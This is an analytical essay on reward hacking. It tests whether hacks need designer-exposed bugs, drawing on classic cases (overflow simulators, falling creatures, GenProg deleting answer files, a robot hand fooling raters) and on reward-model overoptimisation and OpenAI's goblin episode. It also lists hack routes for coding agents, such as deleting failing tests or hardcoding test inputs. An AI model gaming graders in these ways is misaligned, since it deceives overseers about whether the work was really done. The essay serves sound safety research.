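# Whether observed reward hacking depends on exploits the environment designers left exposed

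## What does it mean for an exploit to have been left exposed?

Reward hacking means getting a high score without accomplishing the task the designer intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems in which a program attempts a task, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts towards whatever behaviour scored well. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, used that name for the problem and described it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had gathered around 60 examples by then, including game-playing programs and simulated robots. Many newer cases involve language models that write and run code. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about the business of building training tasks for AI labs, and consistently heard that resistance to reward hacking was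 the quality that mattered most.

People use "left exposed" to make at least three different claims about an exploit, and the evidence bears on them very differently. On a common reading of the known cases, each one needed a flaw that the designers had left exposed, such as a physics bug in a simulator, a carelessly chosen set of permitted actions, or a readable file with the answers in it, and fixing the flaw would stop the behaviour. If that is right, reward hacking in tests mostly reflects sloppy tests and is weak evidence of how the same models would act in well-built environments.

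### A bug-fixing agent and its score

Suppose a company wants a language model to repair a bug in a program. The model works in a loop, reading files, editing them, running commands and looking at the results, until it has nothing more to do. A model working this way is called an agent. Its environment is everything it acts on, which here means the project's files, the command line, and whatever network access the designers allow. Its action space is the set of actions it can take in that environment. An affordance is a particular thing the set-up lets it do, such as editing a file or reading a test. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates affordances from capabilities. For example, a system may be capable of writing to strangers by email but unable to do so because nobody has connected it to a mail server. Designers usually confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment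 that limits, for instance, which other machines it can contact.

A grader then turns the agent's work into a score. In bug-fixing tasks, it runs a set of tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how these tasks are usually built. The builder takes a public software project as it stood before someone fixed a known bug, gives the agent the bug report, and holds back tests that fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in. The number of tests passed is the proxy reward, which is what the grader actually scores. The true objective is a correct repair. A set of ten tests can only approximate that, because it covers ten situations and users will meet many more.

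Scoring the true objective directly is difficult, according to Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021), because designers must write an objective down, and what they can write down is a simplified proxy for what they want. They distinguish the ideal specification (a working program, in this example), the design specification (ten tests out of ten) and the revealed specification, which is what the system actually does. A reward hack is behaviour that meets the design specification but not the ideal one.

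This could happen in several ways. The agent could delete the failing tests, find a copy of the real repair on the machine and paste it in, or, if it can see the test inputs, write code that recognises all ten and returns the expected answers. Each depends on an opening, meaning any feature of the environment, the grader or their surroundings that makes a high score possible without the intended work. This definition does not depend on whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the violation of the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define evaluation cheating by the gap between what a task should measure and how its builders implemented it.

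### Three readings of one claim

On the weakest reading, which we can call the possibility reading, an exploit was left exposed if the environment made the hack possible. This is true of every hack, since an agent cannot delete tests that it has no permission to change. Honest solutions meet the same condition, because an agent also needs permission to change the source code it repairs. No experiment could count against the possibility reading, so it supports no conclusion about how carefully designers built their environments.

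The bug reading makes the stronger claim that the hack needed something broken, either a simulator whose physics went wrong or an action space that let the agent do what the designers meant to rule out. This is an empirical claim, and if it is meant to cover every hack, a single hack in an environment where every part worked as its designers had described would refute it. The agent that recognises the ten test inputs comes close to being such a case. The designers wanted it to edit source files, the test runner reports its results accurately, and the sandbox holds, so only the score fell short.

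For the bug reading to be testable, "bug" has to mean that the environment departs from its own description. A defender could reply that an incomplete set of tests is also a bug. But every reward hack involves, by definition, a score that diverges from the goal, so if an imperfect score counts as a bug, the bug reading becomes the same as the possibility reading and can't be tested.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 firsthand anecdotes, separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment, but describes these categories as somewhat overlapping. Krakovna and colleagues think that even when a hack involves a bug, the underlying problem is a false assumption in the task specification. A simulator bug makes one such assumption false, and a security hole in real traffic-routing software would do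 the same for a system that manages traffic. If they are right, showing that a hack needed a simulator bug would not show that the problem is confined to simulators.

On the foresight reading, an exploit was left exposed if the designers knew about it or should have known. Evidence against this would be that competent people had looked for the exploit and missed it, ideally with a dated record of their search. Whether designers "should have known" is hard to judge afterward, because nearly any exploit looks obvious once an agent has used it. A fair test sets the standard before the first run, for example whether a competent reviewer with the task files and a day to work would have found the exploit.

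The answer changes as tools for finding exploits improve. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) instructed models to look for ways of passing the checks without solving the task as intended, and ran them more than 40,000 times across 1,860 tasks. It confirmed 331 tasks, about 18%, as hackable. The count includes only tasks where these models found an exploit, and because they were told to hack, it doesn't show what they would do unprompted. It does suggest that a determined search can find a fair number of exploits before anyone relies on the benchmark. That favours the foresight reading for those tasks, though a designer ten years earlier could not have run such a search.

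*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a speculative essay, offers an argument of principle on the other side. It locates the fault in the objective, arguing that the model is finding the maximum of the function its trainers gave it, and that as tasks get longer and more complex, the action space grows too large for people to patch every route. If the routes are too many to list, "should have known" is a hard standard to apply. Yet the same essay blames a serious recent incident on avoidable faults in the set-up, including an impossible task and almost no monitoring. One can consistently hold that nobody can foresee every opening and that much of what has gone wrong so far was foreseeable.

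### Four kinds of opening

Sorting openings by what the designers knew makes the foresight reading easier to check case by case. The examples in the table are invented.

| Opening | Position of the designers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | They allowed it for a reason | The agent may edit the test files, because real repairs often need new tests. |
| Overlooked | They could have seen it but missed it | A folder that nobody checked contains the finished repair. |
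| Unknown | They had no way of knowing about it | Under a rare timing condition that no review had turned up, the test runner records a failed test as passed. |
| Planted | They put it there on purpose | The designers leave a file named "answers" in the project to see whether the agent opens it. |

Strictly, the foresight reading fails only for unknown openings. But the deflationary view relies on accusing designers of carelessness, and that accusation fits overlooked openings much better than the rest. Designers leave a granted opening because closing it would take away something the agent needs for honest work, and they add a planted one to measure hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced text games with built-in hacks, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to command-line tasks. It wraps an ordinary environment in a layer that adds a fixed set of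 hacks and automatically flags when the agent uses one. This gives the experimenters a reliable count, but because they choose how often an opening is present, the count cannot show how common openings are elsewhere.

A flaw can go from unknown to overlooked over time. A fault in a test runner is unknown until someone discovers it, but a designer who still uses the unpatched version a year after the fault is published has overlooked it. Any judgment about who left a flaw open therefore needs to specify a date.

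### Three factors in a hack rate

For an agent to earn a score by hacking, an opening has to be reachable, the agent has to find it, and the agent has to use it. So:

hack rate = P(opening reachable) × P(found, given reachable) × P(used, given found)

Here P stands for the share of runs, and "used" means that the agent relied on the opening and got the score. The formula is exact because an agent can only use an opening it has found, and can only find one that is there. For example, if 900 out of 1,000 runs have a reachable opening, and the agent finds it in 360 of those and uses it in 90 of the 360, the hack rate is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.09.

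Suppose the designers now close openings until only 30% of runs have one. If nothing else changes, the rate of reward hacking is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.03, a third of what it was. But the other two factors may change too. Designers tend to close the conspicuous openings first, so the ones left may be harder to find. If the chance of finding one falls to 0.2, the rate drops to 0.015. Both factors could also rise. The remaining openings may be mostly in the hardest tasks, where honest work fails, so the agent searches longer and has more reason to use an opening it finds. If the chance of finding one is 0.8 and the chance of using it is 0.375, the rate is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.09, the same as before.

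The first factor can also be hard to reduce. With three independent openings, each present in half of all runs, the chance that at least one is reachable is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Closing one of them completely lowers that chance only to 0.75.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a version of this multiplication directly in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small language model on maths problems with a second model as the grader. Such graders sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it before training by how often the grader wrongly accepted it. In 12 of their main runs the model came to exploit a pattern, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest product. The acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first pattern in 6 runs, and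 the production rate alone in 2.

That is good evidence that a flaw in the grader does not by itself determine whether reward hacking occurs. But the experiment was artificial, because the model hardly ever produced these patterns naturally and the researchers first had to make them more frequent by fine-tuning. They also note that the two factors can move together outside a controlled setting, for instance when graders accept a format the model already favours. In several runs, a second pattern later overtook the first, which the starting product had not predicted. Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems, which gives some support to the worry about hard tasks.

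The formula counts successful hacks, but a model can also attempt a hack when no exploit is available. *Incident-Arena* (2026) separates attempts from successes. It grades each run for suspicious behaviour and labels a run a "successful exploit" only if the agent both set out to pass the checks by an unintended route and collected the reward. The annotators for *BenchShield* (2026) found attempts that relied on a property of the workspace that had no effect on the grader. In those runs the first factor was zero, but the model was still inclined to hack. Under the formula, closing every opening reduces the success rate to zero, but only an experiment can establish how it affects the attempt rate.

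It is also hard to tell, by observing an agent, whether it has only found an exploit or is using it. An agent that opens a planted answer file may be cheating, or it may be looking around an unfamiliar folder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* discusses this difficulty at some length.

### Necessary conditions and main causes

A hack requires an opening, finding it, and using it, and the hack rate is zero if any of these three factors is zero. Halving any one of them also halves the rate, so the fact that an opening is necessary is no reason to call it the main cause.

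Epidemiologists have a standard way of thinking about this, the causal pie model, which Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014) recommend to biologists in *The causal pie model*. In this model, an outcome occurs when every component of some sufficient set is present. For example, the lights in a house need a bulb, wiring, a closed switch, a grid and a power source. If any of these is missing, the lights stay off, so each is fully a cause, and it makes no sense to ask which is the most causative. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of the tuberculosis bacterium, which is necessary for every case of the disease but never sufficient alone.

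Dharna and colleagues analyse one of their own anecdotes in a similar way. A program learning to play a Pokémon game earned reward for seeing new screens, and it ended up watching animated water and flowers in the starting town. This behaviour depended on a reward for novelty, an environment with random animation and an agent that saw raw pixels. The animation, which might be called the exposed exploit, was just one of these causes.

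A particular exploit is not necessary for reward hacking in the way the bacterium is necessary for its disease, because an agent may still be able to edit the tests if the answer file is gone. Reward hacking strictly requires only that some exploit exists, which is the possibility reading again.

Components do differ in how much of the variation each explains, but this depends on what varies. Wensink and colleagues illustrate this with phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease that requires both a mutated gene and a certain amino acid in the diet. Nearly every diet contains the amino acid, so genes explain who falls ill. If everybody had the mutation and diets differed, diet would explain all of the variation in who falls ill.

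The same is true of benchmarks. When researchers run many models through one set of tasks, every model gets the same openings, so differences in hacking have to come from the models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% in such a comparison. When researchers instead run one model through hardened and unhardened copies of the same task, any systematic difference has to come from the openings. Neither design can show that reward hacking is mainly due to the openings or to the models.

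The disease example also supports the deflationary side. On Earth, genes explain who has phenylketonuria, yet doctors treat it through diet. Similarly, closing openings could be the best available remedy even on a benchmark where openings explain none of the difference between models. That would not show that a model is safe to use where nobody has closed them.

A hack rate alone does not separate the factors. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that a report on reward hacking state the model's opportunity to inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for counting a run as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted once the loophole was closed. It also warns against combining different mechanisms, such as gaming a test suite and manipulating the execution environment, into one rate.

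## Which of the classic cases needed a bug in the physics or the game?

The best-known cases of reward hacking predate language model agents. Twelve of the most familiar date from the 1990s to 2019 and involve simulated creatures, game-playing programs, a program that repairs other programs, and two electronic circuits. People who blame reward hacking on sloppy environments often have cases like these in mind, which makes the twelve a fair first test of the bug reading, the view that every hack depended on a bug.

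Eight of the twelve cases come from evolutionary algorithms and four from reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random candidates. Over many generations, it scores each candidate with a "fitness function", keeps the best, and makes altered copies of them. The fitness function serves as the proxy reward.

Most of these stories spread through two collections. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathers first-hand accounts from people who work with evolutionary algorithms, including seven of the twelve cases. Krakovna's public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes all twelve in a line or two each.

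As before, a fault means that some part of the environment departs from its own description, so a badly chosen score does not count.

### The plane that stopped with no force

In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), Feldt set out to evolve control programs for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. An incoming plane hooks onto a cable, and a computer brakes the two drums of tape attached to the cable. The control program updates the brake pressure for every 10 metres of cable. Feldt ran each program in a simulator and added up its penalties on four criteria, so a perfect program would score zero. The plane had to stop close to a target point, with less than 360 kilonewtons of force on the cable, no more than 2.8 g on the pilot, and no more force on the hook than the airframe could bear.

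Feldt expected the search to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Feldt, it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no errors in the evolutionary algorithm, so suspicion fell on the simulator. The exploit worked like this:

1. The program braked in a way that created an enormous force where the hook meets the cable.
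2. The number was too large for the computer to store, and it rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its last digit.
3. The simulator therefore recorded no force on the hook, and so no dangerous deceleration of the pilot.
4. The penalties for stress vanished, and the program got a perfect score for braking that would probably have wrecked a real plane.

This is a simulator bug, and the hack could not have happened without it. Feldt's results give an idea of how hard the task was without the exploit. Of the 80 evolved programs he reports on, the best failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average failed about 1,300.

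He knew the general risk, since he warned in his paper that the evaluation environment must be free of errors because it is "a single point of failure". He had taken over a simulator that colleagues had used for other research and translated it into another programming language. He overlooked the overflow, which he could have found by testing the simulator with absurdly large forces. An engineer has little reason to run that test, but an evolutionary search can come across such forces because it tries all sorts of things.

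### Faults in a swimming pool, an arcade game and two other programs

Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. When he selected them for swimming, some evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simulator's use of the Euler method, which calculates motion in short time steps and treats speed and acceleration as constant within each.

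A weight on a spring shows why simulation errors can reward fast movement. If the weight oscillates at angular frequency ω and each time step has length h, the simplest Euler method multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, although the true energy stays constant. The error is 0.01% per step for a slow movement with ωh = 0.01 and 25% per step for a fast one with ωh = 0.5, so a body that twitches quickly enough gains energy from the error. These errors were textbook knowledge, so the designers overlooked this exploit too.

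The third fault was in a commercial game. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolutionary algorithm to train neural networks on Atari games, including Q\*bert, in which a character hops between platforms. One network completed the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million. Earlier records were around 24,000.

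Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game did this. The network could not trigger the bug reliably, and the score stayed low in 22 of 30 evaluation runs that used the same network with different starting conditions. Two other networks trained in the same way averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points, so they evidently never found the bug. The bug was always in the game, but whether a network exploited it depended on the network and on luck.

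This case is also the best candidate among the twelve for an exploit nobody knew about. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers had not heard of the bug after decades of play, though those developers had worked on a different version. This is not quite proof, since ordinary players don't search for scoring bugs.

The same experiment produced another trick, which two papers explain differently. A network learned to repeatedly jump off the platforms to lure an enemy off after it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the character loses a life but earns enough points for killing the enemy to gain a new one, which is within the game's rules. Lehman and colleagues report that the game failed to count the death, and call this a known bug. Chrabaszcz is an author of both papers. This trick is not one of the twelve, and it would be hard to classify because the accounts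 disagree about whether it needed a bug.

In the remaining two cases with a fault, the physics and the rules of the game were fine, but other software failed. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose very distant squares, and it learned to open with one. The fault was in the opposing programs, which enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes these moves as invalid, though no rule seems to forbid a distant square on an infinite board.

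The other case is GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one set of experiments, the fitness function rewarded programs whose output was close to the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the files with the correct output when it ran. With nothing to compare against, the scoring function gave full marks to that candidate and all the others.

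It seems fair to say that the scoring function malfunctioned, because it was supposed to measure the distance to a target but returned a perfect distance when there was no target. Lehman and colleagues, however, file the case under misspecified fitness functions and not under bugs. The researchers who ran the experiment could have avoided this mistake, and also the mistake of letting candidate programs delete files that no repair needed to touch.

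### Hacks in which everything worked

Sims's creatures also provide the clearest case that needed no bug in the physics. When he selected them for movement on land, he scored their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or wriggle like snakes. Instead, the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to get further.

For walking, Sims used the same kind of creature and search as in the swimming experiments, but this time no bug was involved. Simulated gravity and friction behaved as they should. A rigid body of height L that topples over moves its centre sideways by about L/2, so a creature 20 metres tall covers 10 metres in a ten-second test even if it cannot walk. A taller creature scores higher. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle to the ground before the measurement began.

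Peter Krcah had a similar result when he evolved creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and sometimes got tall towers that stood still. He then switched to the height of the block that had started lowest. Some creatures evolved a long pole topped by heavy blocks and scored nearly ten times better without jumping. They kicked off, fell head first, and swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

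The flipped Lego block is another case of a badly measured height. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when only finished stacks earned a reward, because random movements almost never stack anything, so the researchers added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In the final version, reaching the brick was worth 0.125, holding it at least 3 centimetres above the table 0.25, and finishing the stack 1.

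While Popov and colleagues were designing these rewards, the arm learned to turn the brick over. They explain that they had calculated the grasping reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick". According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, this point was on the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. The simulator reported the height of that face correctly, so although the choice of point could be called a programming bug, the bug was in the reward and not in the simulated world. The researchers also saw the arm hold on to a brick without stacking it, because stacking meant giving up the grasping reward before the larger one arrived.

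In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, they rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away, and the program learned to ride in a stable loop around the goal. If each step earned a reward equal to the decrease in distance to the goal, and an equal penalty for any increase, a ride that ended where it began would earn exactly zero because the gains and losses would cancel. If only the decreases count, an off-centre loop whose nearest point is 10 metres from the goal and whose farthest is 30 earns 20 metres' worth of reward every lap. The program can collect this reward forever, but it stops earning it if it reaches the goal.

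An agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race. The list gives no sign of a malfunction, and none was needed, because the game keeps awarding points when a boat returns to the same targets. The mistake was to assume that a boat with a high score had raced well.

### Hide-and-seek on moving boxes

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) is a more complicated example. It describes two teams of agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each time step the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents could push themselves in some direction, grab an object in front of them, and lock an object in place. For the first 40% of each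 game the seekers could not move, and nobody scored.

The teams adapted to each other over hundreds of millions of games. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. The researchers thought this would be the end of it. After about 380 million games, however, the seekers found another way in:

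1. A seeker takes an unlocked box to one of the locked ramps.
2. It climbs the ramp and steps onto the box.
3. It grabs the box underneath it and pushes itself forward. The push works whether or not the agent is touching the ground, and because agent and box are now joined, they move together.
4. It rides the box to the shelter and jumps in.

A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because they have nothing to push against. These agents could apply a force to themselves without pushing against anything. But the physics engine calculated the result of that force correctly, and the paper's description of the movement action does not say that an agent has to be on the ground. The environment matched its description, so on a strict reading nothing malfunctioned.

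Baker and colleagues see box surfing less favourably, listing it among "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", alongside other cases in which agents did exploit errors in the simulated physics. It is the only one of the twelve cases that fits the complaint about a careless action space. It is also a doubtful example of reward hacking, since the seekers were supposed to find the hiders and did so, though by unintended means.

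The hiders learned to stop the seekers' box surfing by locking every box before building their shelter, although teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. Nobody had to patch the simulator.

### Two circuits and no simulator

Adrian Thompson's evolved chip involved no simulation. He evolved the internal connections of a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire, so that the circuit would tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly.

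Thompson then tried to work out how the circuit worked. He switched off some elements of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but performance got worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to subtle electromagnetic coupling between parts of the chip. The circuit also relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip and worked only at lab temperatures.

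Nothing in Thompson's experiment had malfunctioned, and the physics was real, so there was no bug to fix. Thompson scored every candidate on one chip in one room, which left an opening for a circuit that worked only there to score as well as one that would work anywhere. He could have known that much, but Lehman and colleagues doubt that a human designer would have considered the coupling or known how to use it, which is a reason to call the opening unknown. They class the result as a valid solution that exceeded expectations. Whether it was a hack depends on what Thompson wanted, since the circuit succeeded on that chip but failed as a general design.

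The evolved radio is less ambiguous. Bird and Layzell reported in 2002 on an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to configure a circuit as an oscillator, a device that generates a regular alternating signal. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, it instead produced a radio that picked up an oscillating signal from neighbouring computers. The exploit relied on the circuit's surroundings, which no designer would normally think of as part of the circuit. Engineers do know that computers give off radio signals, and shielding would have blocked them, so "overlooked" seems the better label, though "unknown" is defensible.

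### Three of twelve, or perhaps seven

| Case | What earned the score | What the program did | Fault | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft landing | Stopping near a target with low forces | Created forces too large to store | Simulator | Overlooked |
| Twitching swimmers | Swimming speed | Gained energy from calculation errors | Simulator | Overlooked |
| Q\*bert | Game points | Triggered endless points after level one | Game | Unknown |
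| Tic-tac-toe | Matches won | Moved so far away that opponents crashed | Opponents' programs | Overlooked |
| GenProg | Closeness to the correct output | Deleted the correct output | Grader | Overlooked |
| Tall creatures | Average ground speed | Fell over | None | Overlooked |
| Hide-and-seek | Seeing the hiders | Rode boxes into the shelter | None, but disputed | Overlooked |
| CoastRunners | Game points | Circled the same targets | None | Overlooked |
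| Lego block | Height of one point on the brick | Turned the brick over | None, but disputed | Overlooked |
| Bicycle | Progress towards the goal | Rode in a loop | None | Overlooked |
| Evolved radio | An oscillating output | Picked up nearby computers | None | Overlooked |
| Thompson's chip | Telling two signals apart | Used quirks of a single chip | None | Unknown |

Three of the twelve cases needed a bug in the physics or the game, two needed a fault in other software, and seven needed no fault. Two of those seven are disputed, and counting them as faults would leave five. Excluding Thompson's chip, which may not have been a hack, would leave four, and one is enough to refute the bug reading. The tall creatures are the strongest counterexample because Sims co-wrote the account and the physics is simple enough to check by hand.

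The cases fit the foresight reading better. Somebody could have foreseen ten of the twelve openings, roughly as the deflationary view predicts. However, none of these cases has a record of anyone searching for exploits before the first run, so calling the openings "overlooked" relies on hindsight, which Lehman and colleagues warn readers to distrust.

### Why the share of bugs is not a rate

These twelve cases became famous by being surprising or funny, so they don't show that a quarter of all reward hacks exploit bugs in physics or games. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, offers a video with a reel of bloopers.

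Krakovna's list has the same problem indirectly. Readers can submit cases through an online form, and many entries come from earlier lists, including at least fourteen that can be traced to the collection by Lehman and colleagues. A single project can also have several entries. Sims's creatures, for example, have separate entries for falling, twitching and clapping their body parts together. The number of entries therefore depends partly on how finely someone divided each project into cases.

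Among the twelve cases, the share that involved a fault in the physics or the game varies greatly by source. Five of the seven in the collection by Lehman and colleagues involved one, compared with none of the other five. This is unsurprising because that collection has a whole category for programs that exposed bugs.

Physics and game bugs could be overrepresented in the lists, because glitches make good videos, or underrepresented, because researchers who find that their simulator is broken usually fix it and carry on without publishing anything. If hacks with such a bug are r times as likely to reach a list as other hacks, the odds in the list are r times the true odds. Three of the twelve cases involve such a bug and nine don't, so the odds among them are 1 to 3. If r is 4, the true odds are 1 to 12, and about 8% of hacks involve such a bug. If r is ¼, the true odds are 4 to 3, and the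 share is about 57%. Nobody has measured r, and these estimates ignore the uncertainty from having only twelve cases.

Lehman and colleagues think the gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected is probably the most common way evolutionary algorithms surprise people. This judgment by experienced practitioners goes against the bug reading, but it is not a count. A different dozen from Krakovna's list would give a different total, since the list also contains more physics glitches, several flawed learned reward models, and a robot hand that only appeared to its human raters to be grasping an object. The lists also leave out training runs without hacks, so they cannot show how often reward hacking happened.

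## Can a reward be hacked when nothing in the environment is broken?

In most of the classic cases, a designer wrote the score as a formula. Many goals are hard to write that way, so the score comes from a human judge or a model trained to predict human judgments. An agent can then raise its score by producing whatever the judge happens to favour, using only ordinary outputs such as movements or text, without exploiting a glitch or an unprotected file.

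### The claw in front of the camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without showing them a score. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict those choices, and the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward. If two clips have predicted rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), which is about 73% when r₁ is one point higher than r₂. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

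OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a robot that learned to fool its judges. Instead of grasping an object as it was supposed to, it put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the object on video. The simulator and camera worked properly, and the arm made only movements it was supposed to be able to make. The judges could not see depth well enough to tell a hand around the object from a hand in front of it.

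The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. In the terms used so far, the opening was overlooked, since anyone who has seen a photo of a friend seeming to hold up the Leaning Tower of Pisa could in principle have thought of it.

A reward model can also be wrong when the comparisons it learns from are correct. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, when the agent still played badly. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on and on. A program that knew the real score made the comparisons in these tests, so human error can't explain the result. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early games. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked much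 better.

### Too much of a good score

AI companies use the same method to train chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises a reward model too hard. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers replaced them with the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the gold score. They used labels from this model to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking both the proxy score and the gold score.

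They did this with reinforcement learning and with a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the outputs from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gains are gone. For reinforcement learning the formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

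Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still fitted. The formula therefore predicted results that had not been used to choose it. Larger proxies and more training data delayed or softened the decline. A larger language model did not overoptimise more, although they tried only two sizes.

An imperfect judge does not always lead to bad results under heavy optimization pressure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which overrates every answer by the same amount still picks the right one. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would grow more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. They attribute the fall they observed mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance,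 if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favour length and continues to do so even when answers become much too long.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small example. A model produces one of three answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The first two each appear 49% of the time and the third 2%. The proxy correctly scores the first answer above the second, but for a spurious reason it scores the third highest. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives the following averages.

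| Answers to choose from (n) | Chance that the proxy picks the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

The proxy is useful when there are four answers to choose from, because it usually scores the good answer above the mediocre one. With a hundred answers, the rare bad answer nearly always turns up, and the proxy gives it the top score every time. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes that performance with real reward models depends much more on the proxy's accuracy among the best answers than on its average accuracy.

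Gao and colleagues took their gold score from another model, so they could not measure the errors human judges make, like those in the claw example. They also used models from the GPT-3 generation. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. Correcting those methods for their bias towards long answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

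*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a recent case from legal reasoning, in which a language model was tested on 84 held-out questions at three early points in its training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while the number of correct answers fell from 42 to 37 and then to 28. After training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it used to get right, and only 4 right that it used to get wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and much more legal jargon. From the first of these measurements onward, accuracy only fell, whereas Gao and colleagues saw an initial improvement.

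### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that reached ordinary users. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. OpenAI noticed the increase while investigating users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar, after a safety researcher asked for the two words to be included.

The cause became clearer a few months later, with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without mentions of goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to favour the answers that mentioned them.

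The reward applied only to answers given under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit, partly by reusing answers the model had written. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to give that model an extra instruction for coding.

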